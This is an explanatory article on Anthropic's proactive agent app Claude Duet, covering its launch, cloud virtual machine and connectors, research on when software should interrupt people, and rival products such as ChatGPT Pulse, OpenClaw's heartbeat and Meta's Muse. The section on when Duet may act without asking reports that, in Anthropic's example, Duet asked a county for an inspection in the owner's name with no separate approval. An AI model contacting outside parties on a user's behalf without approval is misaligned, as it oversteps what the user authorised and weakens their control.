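# Claude Duet's morning briefs and periodic account checks

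## What Claude Duet is and how it differs from an assistant that waits

Claude Duet is an app from the AI company Anthropic. It uses Claude, the company's family of AI models, to read its user's email, calendar and other work accounts, and to write to the user when something seems to need attention. Most AI assistants wait for someone to type a question, but Duet can send the first message.

The owner of the invented café company in *Claude Duet*, Anthropic's product page for the app, might have a day like the following, though the timing is illustrative. The owner wakes up and learns from a short brief that a job candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m. and that a $410,000 contract renewal has come back with changes. Duet then sends nothing for hours. Around midday it sends one message saying that it has filled in the county's health permit form and needs approval to pay the $640 fee. The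 owner approves and goes back to work. In the evening the owner asks for an updated investor presentation, switches off the phone, and finds the slides ready the next morning. Because the page is advertising, it shows what Anthropic wants Duet to do, not how reliably Duet does it.

### The launch

Anthropic opened Duet on 21 October 2026 as a research preview, an early release to a limited group. Access is through a waitlist, with the first places going to US subscribers on Pro and Max, two of the company's paid plans for individuals, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). In *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, Shao (2026) reported for Fortune that customers on Team and Enterprise, the plans for organisations, have to wait. Duet runs on claude.ai, the Claude website, and as a separate app for iOS and Android.

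Subscribers pay nothing extra during the preview, and Shao notes that Anthropic has not disclosed a price for afterward. However, Duet shares its usage limits (caps on how much Claude a subscriber can use in a given period) with ordinary Claude chats, so its background checks use part of the allowance even on days when the user writes nothing.

Ten days after the launch, Bonifacic (2026) was still telling Engadget's readers to join the waitlist in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*. As of 25 November, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) had no entry on Duet after the one for launch day. Shao suggests that a shortage of computing capacity could slow admissions, but adds that Anthropic has not linked the waitlist to one. Few people outside the company can have used Duet for long, and most of what anyone knows about how it works comes from Anthropic, whose description the launch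 coverage mostly repeats.

Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic says the model matches Claude Fable 5.1, launched three weeks earlier, on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Running costs probably matter more for Duet than for a chatbot, since Duet works through the day whether or not anyone is talking to it. In the announcement, though, Anthropic emphasizes judgment, saying it built Duet to decide which matters need the user, which can wait, and when to ask before going ahead. Early testers may or may not find that Duet meets this goal.

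Anthropic aims the app at professionals and small business owners, people who handle their own invoices, payroll and customer follow-ups. Sharma (2026) thought in *Google's Gemini Intelligence has a new Android competitor* that any power user might like it. But Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that Duet will treat personal errands, such as booking tickets, as less urgent than business. Someone who wants help mainly with family life may be better served by Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, the rivals named in CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026).

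### Language models, agents and connectors

Claude is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. The model runs only when something sends it text, so the model itself does not monitor an inbox in between. It also produces only text, so it needs other software to open a calendar or send an email.

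The model becomes an agent when that other software runs it in a loop with tools. For example, to handle unpaid invoices, one of the jobs Shao mentions, the software gives the model an instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a request to use one of them, say to list overdue invoices in the accounting program QuickBooks. The software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result, requests recent emails from the customer who owes money, finds no promise of payment, and drafts a reminder. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished or needs a decision from a person.

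Anthropic had a product of this sort well before Duet. In January 2026 it introduced Cowork, which takes on office tasks such as reports and spreadsheets. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cowork makes a plan after the user sets a task and carries it out with far more agency than a regular Claude conversation has.

The tools that matter most for Duet are connectors, which let Claude read from another service and sometimes act in it. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, the Gmail connector can search, read, draft and label emails, and can also send, reply to and forward them, for which Claude asks the user's approval by default. The Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read until July 2026, when, according to the release notes, Anthropic added tools for sending email, managing calendar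 events and creating files. Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, stayed read-only. Anthropic advertises Duet as working with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins (add-on packages for Claude), but this is the number a user could link, and it is little evidence of how well Duet works with any one of them.

### Who starts the conversation

A prompt-driven assistant acts only after its user writes to it. This includes simple chatbots as well as agents that can work alone for an hour once someone starts them. A proactive agent is an AI system that can start work or a conversation without a new request from its user.

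Duet differs from an assistant that waits because it can begin without an assignment. CBS News misses this difference when it explains "proactive agent" as one that takes autonomous actions to complete the tasks its customers assign, which would fit nearly any agent. In the earlier example of the job candidate whose other offer expires at 6 p.m., a prompt-driven assistant with access to the owner's email could find the deadline in seconds if asked, but an owner who has forgotten the candidate won't ask. Shao describes the aim as sparing users some of the work of figuring out what to ask for, and Sharma contrasts Duet's notifications with assistants that people must keep checking in with.

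Scheduled tasks fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of a user who schedules Monday's client preparation for 6 a.m. Claude then reads the email threads and recent news, builds a briefing document, and leaves a follow-up email as an unsent draft. The user doesn't type anything on Monday morning, but has already chosen the task and the time. Duet's morning brief also arrives every day, but Duet chooses the contents from everything it can see across the connected apps. For the rest of the day, it also decides whether to write at all.

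A proactive agent takes over the job of noticing what needs the user's attention, which a prompt-driven assistant leaves to the user. It can get this wrong by writing about something that did not need the user or by staying silent about something that did. Dotson reports that Anthropic concedes Duet, as an early and experimental version, might misread an email thread or misjudge what is urgent, and that the company hopes to learn from the preview how the app fails.

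### Why Duet has its own computer

When someone writes to a prompt-driven assistant, at least one of their devices is on. An agent that writes first can't rely on that. Something has to start the model at the right times and give it the new emails, even while the user is asleep or on a plane. Shao reports that Duet checks the connected accounts every few hours. If those checks ran on the user's laptop, they would stop when the lid closed, and the user would get no warning about the 6 p.m. deadline.

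Duet therefore runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud. A virtual machine is a computer that exists in software. It has its own operating system, files and programs, but shares the hardware of a larger computer with other virtual machines. That hardware is in a data centre and stays on even when the user's devices are off.

Anthropic has offered Cowork both on the user's computer and in the cloud, which shows why it matters where an agent runs. One feature, Dispatch, lets a user send Claude a job by phone and have it done on their desktop computer. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* says that the computer must be awake with the Claude app open. A cloud session keeps working when the user's computer is off. Anthropic's help page for Cowork in the cloud adds that scheduled tasks run there with no device online, and that the same sessions and files are available on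 desktop, web and mobile. These sources describe Cowork, but any agent that is supposed to message first faces the same constraint, because it can only do so while the machine it runs on is awake.

The second reason for a separate machine is containment. Anthropic says Duet can build dashboards and web apps, which requires writing and running code, and some of that code will be faulty. Duet also reads emails from strangers. In the desktop version of Cowork, Anthropic runs Claude's code inside a dedicated virtual machine, which software called a hypervisor isolates from the rest of the user's computer. The virtual machine also filters its own network traffic. A mistake there can damage files inside the virtual machine without affecting those outside it. However, this isolation doesn't stop the agent from sending a mistaken email through a connector, since connectors exist to reach outside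 the virtual machine.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Anthropic still calls the desktop the full Cowork experience, because that is the only place Claude can also use the files and browser on the user's own computer. An agent in a data centre gets its information about the user mostly through connectors, so it can't read a contract saved only on a laptop. Duet also can't show the user its browser, which Dotson lists among its current limits, so the user sees the finished document or the question and has to take the steps in between largely on trust.

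### Three meanings of "proactive"

The word covers at least three kinds of behaviour, and someone could want one without the others. Without being asked, an agent can tell its user something, prepare work such as a draft reply, or act on the outside world by sending the reply, paying a fee or moving a meeting.

Telling the user something, preparing a draft and acting need different permissions. To tell the user about a deadline, an agent only has to read. To prepare a draft, it also needs somewhere to keep its work, which the virtual machine provides. To act, it needs a connector that can change things in somebody else's system. Mistakes also become more serious in that order. A needless message wastes some of the user's attention, a needless draft also wastes part of the usage limits and the time it takes to read and discard, and an email sent to the wrong investor can't be recalled.

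Anthropic plainly claims that Duet tells users things without being asked. Duet does this in the morning brief and in messages during the day, which Anthropic says come "only when something needs your attention". The company's own example doesn't quite fit that description. While discussing the new café with its owner, Duet mentions that the installation of an espresso machine has slipped to 10 November and that the schedule still works. The owner doesn't need to do anything about this, but was already in the conversation and so lost very little by reading it.

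Anthropic also claims, less prominently, that Duet prepares work without being asked. In the announcement, it describes Duet completing "tasks you ask of it", which would fit a prompt-driven assistant just as well. On the product page, however, Anthropic writes that Duet "drafts next steps", and in the sample brief Duet has already drafted refunds for 27 wrong delivery orders from the weekend. An owner could hardly have requested those refunds before the orders went wrong, though a standing instruction might cover them (the example mentions none). Shao also understands Duet to find unpaid invoices and draft the reminders without waiting for a prompt.

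Anthropic's wording varies on when Duet may act without asking. According to the announcement, Duet checks with the user "before it acts on your behalf", with no exceptions stated. On the product page, Duet waits for approval "when it matters", and the announcement also lists when to check first among the things Duet decides. Dotson took the company to mean that Duet double-checks before important actions, which leaves open what it does before unimportant ones. The café example includes one such action. Duet asks before it pays the $640 permit fee and, in another exchange, before it emails a presentation to an investor. But once the owner has approved the fee, Duet reports that it has also asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November, and the example contains no separate approval for that request. The request went to a public authority in the owner's name and proposed dates the owner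 had not seen, though most owners would probably be glad of it.

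## Research on when software should interrupt people, 1999 to 2019

An agent that can message a user unprompted has to judge whether each message is worth the interruption. Researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed, mostly with email. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research formulated it mathematically in 1999. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presented Horvitz's work in spring 2026 as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

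In the late 1990s, one camp of interface designers wanted software agents that sense what a user is doing and act on it, and another wanted better tools for people to operate themselves. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), tried to combine the two. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz complained that existing agents guessed badly about what users needed, chose poor moments to act, and took too little account of the harm a wrong guess could do. Several of his twelve design principles address these problems. For example, an agent should consider how busy the user is, ask when it is unsure, and be easy to dismiss.

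### When an alert is worth its cost

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut looked for a date and time in the email and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't find a specific time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month.

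There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and weights it by its probability. The software should act when acting has the higher expected utility. As the probability that the user wants help rises, the expected utility of acting rises and that of not acting falls, and the two are equal at some threshold probability.

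The simplest version for alerts needs only three numbers. Suppose an item needs the user with probability *p*. If it does and the software stays silent, the user loses *L*. An alert always costs *c* in lost attention, and it prevents the loss. Silence then costs *pL* on average, so the software should alert when

*pL* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L*.

In Horvitz's terms, an alert has utility −*c* whether or not the item needed the user. Silence has utility −*L* if the item needed the user and 0 if it didn't.

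Suppose an alert takes 2 minutes of the user's time (*c*), and the user loses 50 minutes if no alert is sent when one is needed (*L*). The threshold is then 2/50, or 4%. An item with a 10% chance of needing the user is worth an alert, because without one the user would lose 5 minutes on average. At a 2% chance, the average loss is only 1 minute, which is less than the alert takes, so the software should stay silent.

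The threshold depends on the user's situation. If the user is deep in other work and would lose 10 minutes to an interruption, it rises to 10/50, or 20%, and the item with a 10% chance should wait. It also rises to 20% if an interruption still takes 2 minutes but the user would lose only 10 minutes by finding out later. Horvitz points out that being rushed has the opposite effect, since missing something then does more harm. If *L* is 200, the threshold falls to 1%.

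With a threshold of 4%, an agent should send a message about an item that has a 5% chance of needing the user, even though 19 out of 20 such messages will be false alarms, meaning messages about things that did not need the user. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant interrupts too often. However, this simple calculation ignores how false alarms affect the user's habits. A user who learns to ignore half the messages gets only half the benefit, and if each message still takes 2 minutes, the threshold doubles to 8%.

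Horvitz also considers a third option, asking the user. Asking is usually less annoying than doing something unwanted, but less useful than doing what the user wanted. Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The software should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. LookOut let users set both thresholds.

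### Waiting, and putting messages together

People check their email even without alerts, so an alert usually just lets them see a message sooner. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) calculates the value of an alert by multiplying the rate at which the message loses value by the time until the user would have looked at it unprompted. The software should send the alert when that value outweighs the disruption to the user.

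How disruptive an alert is depends on what the user is doing, which the software can only infer. Their model uses the calendar, the time of day, keyboard and mouse activity, and sound in the office to estimate the probability that the user is, for example, writing, travelling or in a meeting. It then averages the disruption an alert would cause over those states.

Horvitz and colleagues also work out when to combine several messages into one alert. The values of the messages add up, while the time the alert takes from the user grows with the amount of information in it. Take ten items that each have a 3% chance of needing the user, again with *L* at 50. Each is worth 1.5 minutes, so none justifies an alert that takes 2. Together they are worth 15, so if a summary of all ten takes 5 minutes to read, the user gains 10 minutes. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding the values overestimates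 the total when several messages concern the same matter.

The researchers tested how well software could recognize urgent email. They trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages, using clues such as deadlines, direct requests and whether the sender was a person or a mailing list. One of the researchers then rated the urgency of 200 emails from three days on a scale from 1 to 100, and the ratings correlated at 0.9 with the classifier's scores. This is an impressive result for 1999, but it comes from the inbox of one person, who had helped build the system. It also doesn't show that the alerts made anyone better off. The group gave an early version to many Microsoft employees for testing, but the paper has no measurements of how they fared.

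The value of *c* also differs from person to person. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017) describes a survey of phone users by Rosenthal and colleagues, which found that some people don't mind interruptions at work while others find them a serious disruption. Software that uses a single threshold for all users will therefore send too much to some and too little to others.

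### What interruptions cost

Experiments give some idea of what value *c* should have in Horvitz's framework. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager with a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes by phone or instant message with questions that needed an immediate response. The questions were about human resources in one set and unrelated topics in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

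The interrupted participants spent less time on the emails. They took 20.3 minutes with related questions and 20.6 with unrelated ones, compared with 22.8 without interruptions. These times exclude the interruptions themselves, so they don't show that people finished the whole job sooner. Interrupted participants made no more errors and were just as polite, but they wrote somewhat shorter emails, which may account for part of the time saved.

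Average stress, on a 20-point scale, rose from 6.9 without interruptions to 9.5 with related questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones. Frustration, time pressure and effort also rose. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this strains them. A company that measured only how quickly its users finished their work could therefore conclude that interruptions do no harm.

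It is hard to estimate from this study how much of a burden one message from an assistant would be. The participants faced about ten interruptions in 20 minutes and couldn't put off any of them, whereas a phone owner can leave a notification for later. According to the paper, the study can't show whether people would get used to the interruptions or whether the stress would build up.

### Fewer notifications, or none

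Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested batched notifications in daily life in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). They recruited smartphone owners in India through an online labour market and analysed data from 237 of them, with an average age of 30. After a week of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups for two weeks. A custom Android app delivered each group's notifications either as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Everyone could still open any app to check for new messages. Participants answered questions about their day each evening.

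The average answers to some of these questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Today I felt... | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| able to concentrate easily | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
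| I was missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

People whose notifications were delivered three times a day concentrated better, felt more productive and were less stressed than those whose notifications arrived as usual. Hourly delivery made people feel less interrupted but otherwise made no clear difference. The phrase "lower productivity" in the paper's abstract is apparently a misprint, since the data and the researchers' own summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, indicate the opposite.

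The people who got no notifications felt the least interrupted, but they didn't concentrate significantly better than the group with normal notifications, and they were more anxious. Fitz and colleagues attribute the anxiety to fear of missing out, which they think may also have used up any attention freed by the lack of notifications. But the group with three deliveries worried at least as much about missing important notifications and was not significantly more anxious than the group with normal notifications, so that worry can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the worry is easier to tolerate when the next delivery is only hours away.

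These results are less solid than they look in the table. The differences are mostly around half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared the groups on 28 measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the weaker results could be due to chance. They also excluded 108 participants (31%) who answered too few surveys, though the dropout was similar across groups. Nearly all the measures were self-reports. The one objective measure, how often people unlocked their phones, averaged 37 with three deliveries a day and 57 with normal delivery, but the difference among the four groups fell just short of statistical significance.

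### Google Now

Meanwhile, millions of people already had phones that could show them information before they asked for it. Google launched Google Now in 2012 with version 4.1 of Android, its phone operating system. Google said in *Android @ I/O* (2012) that the service would show the weather before the user's day started, the traffic before the trip to work, and the score while a favourite team was playing. Each piece of information appeared on a "card", a small panel on the screen.

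A card could be triggered by several kinds of data, including the user's location, past searches, Gmail and Google Calendar, according to Search Engine Land's *The Amazing “Google Now”* (2013). Google Now combined these with public information. For instance, if a flight confirmation arrived in Gmail, it looked up the flight's status, and if the phone was near a subway station, it could show departure times. By 2015, Time reported, it could also use someone's usual commute and live traffic to recommend when to leave home.

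The guesses were sometimes wrong. The Search Engine Land writer had attended a conference at Chelsea Football Club, and Google Now inferred that he was a fan. He could remove the team from a list or swipe the card away. In Horvitz's terms, a card that sits on a screen until the user opens it has a very small *c*, so it can be worth showing even when it is probably irrelevant. The same guess would be much more annoying if it arrived as a message that made the phone buzz.

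Google Now could read little outside Google's own services. A flight confirmation sent to a Yahoo, Microsoft or Apple address produced no card, and Google Now didn't use searches made on Bing. Other companies' apps could not supply cards until January 2015, when *Google app update* (Chennapragada, 2015) announced cards from 40 of them, including Airbnb and Lyft. Google or its partners also designed each type of card in advance, such as cards for flights, parcels and restaurant reservations. An ordinary email in which a job candidate mentions that another offer expires at 6 p.m. would not fit any of these types.

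Google gradually dropped the Google Now name and moved the cards into something closer to a news service. Brewin (2016), in *Google app update*, described a new layout that separated interests such as sports and entertainment from the other cards. In July 2017, Search Engine Land's *Google Now is dead, long live ‘the feed’* described a feed that Google adjusts to the user's level of interest in each topic. By then Google had also launched Google Assistant, which people used mainly by talking to it.

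This does not prove that people disliked hearing from software first. Users had to opt in to the service, and Google told Time that it was seeing "strong growth" but would not disclose how many people used it. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether Google Now lacked users or Google preferred a feed.

### What follows for a brief and for messages during the day

The case for a daily brief is fairly good in theory. It can collect items that are too unlikely or too minor to justify a message each, and the user can read them together at a convenient time. The trial by Fitz and colleagues fits this, but it tested three deliveries a day rather than one. More importantly, their app held back notifications that people would otherwise have received, whereas a brief like Duet's adds to what the user's email and calendar apps already send. Users would get the calm of the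 batched group only if they switched those other notifications off, and then they would depend on the brief to include everything important.

For messages during the day, the relevant loss is what the user would miss by waiting for the next brief or until they would look anyway. This can be very different from how important the matter is. A $410,000 contract renewal that the client expects back next week can wait until tomorrow morning with almost nothing lost. The email about the job candidate's deadline can't wait that long if it arrives at 10 a.m. and the offer expires at 6 p.m. An agent that wrote about everything important would send too many messages. It would send fewer, more useful ones if it looked for things about to lose their value. Fitz and colleagues list the lack of this distinction as a limitation of their app, which delayed urgent and trivial notifications alike.

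The anxious group in that trial suggests that an assistant's silence has drawbacks too. Someone who hears nothing for hours doesn't know whether nothing happened or the assistant missed something. But the app in the trial stayed silent even when something urgent happened, while Duet is supposed to write in those cases. That might reassure people if they have seen it work. The trial didn't test such an arrangement, so its results don't show whether it would.

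The formula's main weakness is that it depends on accurate estimates of *p* and *L*, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. With the threshold at 4%, an agent that mistakes a 1% chance for a 5% chance will send a message whose benefit is, on average, a quarter of the harm done by the interruption. Similarly, an agent that puts *L* at 50 when it is really 5 will use a threshold of 4% instead of the correct 40%. LookOut only had to recognize emails about meetings, and the classifier by Horvitz and colleagues only had to rank emails by urgency. An agent for a small business has to judge invoices, permits, contracts and job candidates, often without knowing what the owner has already dealt with by phone. In 2024, researchers began testing whether language models can make such judgments.

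## From scheduled prompts to agents that message first, 2025 to October 2026

Between January 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and an open-source project called OpenClaw released assistants that message people without a new request, without waiting for the results of those tests. The early assistants left nearly every decision to the user. Later ones made more of the decisions themselves, though the shift was uneven. The products differ in what starts a run of the model, what the model can read, who decides whether to send a message, and what else the system may do.

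### ChatGPT's scheduled tasks

OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks in ChatGPT on 14 January 2025. The user types a request and a time, ChatGPT stores both, and a timer later runs the request as if the user had just typed it. *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025), published in Fortune, gives reminders and weekly news briefings as typical uses. In *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes trying a reminder within about a day of the launch and receiving it by email.

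According to 9to5Google, OpenAI described this as letting ChatGPT "proactively reach out" and gave three examples: a briefing on AI news each afternoon, daily French practice, and a reminder of a mother's birthday. In all three, the user has chosen the subject and the time, and the message arrives whether or not there is anything worth reading. A task improves on an ordinary reminder app because the model writes something new each time it runs. A café owner could set a task as a reminder of a job candidate's 6 p.m. deadline, but only if the owner already knew about it.

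A later update let ChatGPT's scheduled tasks search the web and connected apps and alert the user only when something had changed, The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who writes "Let me know when my package is delivered". ChatGPT then checks Gmail every hour, compares what it finds with earlier runs, and can stop once the package has arrived. The user still chooses what to watch for, but the model now decides whether the latest emails are worth a message.

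As of October 2026, free users can have up to 3 active tasks, each running at most once a day. Paying users can run tasks hourly, with up to 5 active on Plus and 15 on Pro. One task can be very broad, so these limits matter less than they seem to. An owner could ask for an hourly check of the inbox for anything urgent, which would come fairly close to what Duet offers. But the owner has to think of doing this and write instructions that cover job candidates, permits and contracts without listing them all.

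OpenAI has made at least one exception to the rule that the user creates the task. When a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, ChatGPT may set up a weekly update by itself, which the user can pause or delete.

### ChatGPT Pulse

OpenAI released Pulse on 25 September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers, at first only on phones. Users no longer had to choose the subject. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argued for the feature on the grounds that a chatbot that waits to be asked is "limited by what you know to ask for".

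Each night, ChatGPT reviewed the user's past chats, its memory (stored facts about the user) and any feedback on earlier editions. It guessed what would be useful, researched it, and showed the results as a set of cards in the morning. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, though both connections were off by default. With the calendar connected, ChatGPT might draft a meeting agenda, suggest buying a birthday gift, or recommend restaurants for a trip. It could not act in other people's systems.

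The model chose the contents of Pulse but not whether to write, since an edition came out every morning. Because of that schedule, Pulse also couldn't help with anything that came up and expired between editions, as the job candidate's deadline might.

OpenAI tried to keep Pulse short. Each edition had an end, and cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* still called it a new feed to scroll, and questioned how often people want a language model to message them unprompted. The comparison has some basis. Google Now had also ended up as a feed, and Pulse drew on news and trends as well, including subjects related to those the user had looked into.

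OpenAI gave Pulse to a group of college students for early feedback, and many of them started to find it useful only after they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. OpenAI also warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. Better reading of email wouldn't necessarily prevent that kind of false alarm.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse within 14 days. Users who liked the daily updates could ask for a scheduled task instead, such as one that gives suggestions based on past chats and emails. OpenAI explained on the feature's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to some action, and let the user steer. It also mentioned "strong engagement" with tasks but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many people had used Pulse, or whether and why they stopped. The explanation fits what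 the students reported, and a brief based entirely on guesses may be less useful than one the reader has helped direct.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. In early January 2026, when its developers still called it Clawdbot, it already had a periodic check (a timed run in which an agent looks things over and decides whether to write). They named this check the heartbeat. Because OpenClaw publishes its default settings and even the wording of its prompt, the heartbeat shows in unusual detail how such a check can work:

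1. **Timer.** A heartbeat is due every 30 minutes, or every hour if the user connects OpenClaw to Claude with an Anthropic login. OpenClaw skips it outside any active hours the user has set, and postpones it while the agent is busy with other work.
2. **Instruction file.** The user can write a short checklist in a text file named HEARTBEAT.md. A typical line asks for a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. Items can have their own intervals, such as 30 minutes for email and two hours for the calendar. If the file exists but is empty, or if no item is due, OpenClaw doesn't run the model at all.
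3. **Model run.** OpenClaw sends the model a standard prompt as if the user had written it. The prompt tells the model to read the file, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. This is a full run of the agent, so it can use tools to look at an inbox before it replies.
4. **Silence or message.** If the reply is just the code, OpenClaw discards it and the user sees nothing. Any other reply counts as an alert. OpenClaw forwards alerts to a chat app if the user has chosen a destination, but the default is none, so a new installation does its checks without messaging anyone.

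Pulse had to produce something every morning, whereas the heartbeat lets the model run its checks and send nothing. In Horvitz's terms, the model now judges whether an alert is worth the interruption. The standard prompt contains no probabilities or costs, only the phrase "needs attention", which the model has to interpret for each user. The user can define it more narrowly in the checklist. Without a checklist file, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

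The prompt has become stricter. The version in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), documentation dated 7 January, told the model to consider outstanding tasks and to check up on "your human" sometimes during the day. The later prompt drops both instructions and forbids the model to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. OpenClaw doesn't give a reason for the change, but presumably the broader prompt led agents to bring up matters that people had already dealt with.

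The way an agent's replies are handled can also cause a miss, meaning that something needed the user's attention but the agent didn't report it in time. OpenClaw discards a reply that begins or ends with the code if the remaining text is 300 characters or fewer. If the model writes a short warning that the candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m. but mistakenly ends it with the code, the owner never gets the warning. OpenClaw instructs the model to leave the code out of alerts, and it also offers a separate tool that lets the model specify whether to notify the user.

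Checking more often costs more. If emails arrive at random times, an hourly check finds them after 30 minutes on average, and a check every 30 minutes finds them after 15. Halving the delay doubles the number of runs, from 24 a day to 48. By default, each run includes the whole conversation so far, which OpenClaw estimates at roughly 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for). At 48 runs a day, that comes to 4.8 million tokens, most of them used on checks that find nothing new.

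Users can instead start each heartbeat in a fresh session, which uses only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each time, or at most 240,000 a day. But then the model can't see the earlier conversation. If the owner wrote yesterday that the candidate had accepted, the agent might still send an alert about the deadline, unless it had saved that fact somewhere it checks.

### Anthropic's steps before Duet

Anthropic moved toward proactive agents more gradually. It launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 for Max subscribers with a Mac. Claude started work only when the user set a task. Axios reported that it could work in one folder the user had picked, for example to turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude updated the user only about that task.

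Cowork later gained scheduled tasks, such as the Monday client briefing. Users had the same control over these as they'd had over ChatGPT's tasks in 2025, but Cowork could also work with email and files, while ChatGPT's early tasks mostly produced text. In May, Anthropic's product head, Cat Wu, talked about Claude acting before anyone asks it to, and the press reported on an unreleased Anthropic tool called Orbit.

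In June Anthropic brought the idea to the workplace chat service Slack with Claude Tag, a research preview for Team and Enterprise customers. Colleagues can write @Claude in a channel to give it a task. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*, Claude Tag also has an "ambient mode", in which Claude follows the conversation and joins in when it judges that the team could use a reminder, a summary or information from elsewhere in the company. It can also follow up on forgotten tasks.

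Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* makes Claude Tag seem less independent. There, Claude responds when someone mentions it and does unprompted work through "routines" that people set up from a channel. A routine can be a scheduled job, a standing instruction to watch a channel, or a subscription to changes in a piece of software. The two accounts are compatible if someone first tells Claude to watch a channel and Claude then judges which messages deserve a response. On that reading, Claude Tag resembles ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, but watching a channel is a much broader task than watching a package.

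Administrators choose which channels, tools and information each Claude can reach. It uses its own accounts in other services, not an employee's. Its memory is tied to the channel, so a Claude set up for legal work can't pass its memories to the engineering channel.

A message in a shared channel interrupts everyone who reads it. Suppose ten colleagues each lose 2 minutes to the same message, and only one of them would lose 50 minutes if it weren't sent. The threshold is then 20/50, or 40%, compared with 4% for a private message. An agent in a shared channel should therefore stay silent about many things that would justify a private message.

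On 7 July Anthropic began offering Cowork in the cloud, on the web and on phones, again starting with Max subscribers. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone* said Claude would send the user the result, or a question when the user had to make a decision. The user or a schedule still started each piece of work, so Claude's messages were about that work and not the rest of the user's inbox.

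Anthropic also published figures on what people did with Cowork, from a sample of 1.2 million sessions in the last two weeks of May. Business tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets and building reports made up 33.4% of sessions, writing and other content 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%. Many users were evidently doing the kind of administrative work for which Anthropic later advertised Duet. But the figures cover work that people had decided to hand over, so they don't show how many would welcome a message about something they hadn't mentioned.

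### Meta's Muse

Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse is the app people talk to, but Meta's language models, including Muse Wonder, also have "Muse" in their names. At launch the app ran on a model called Muse Spark.

People can give Muse a single task, such as booking a trip, or a goal that takes weeks, such as selling a car for a good price. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta writes that Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. It also makes unprompted suggestions based on details the user may have mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or suggest a menu for their dinner party. Users talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp.

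Meta doesn't say in the announcement how often Muse checks for changes, so its delays can't be compared with OpenClaw's 30 minutes. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that users can adjust how proactive Muse is.

Muse can do far more than Pulse could. It has its own virtual machine and browser, and it can fill in forms, negotiate, send email and make purchases. It can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that generates single-use card numbers. The user decides whether Muse may only read each connected app or also make changes in it.

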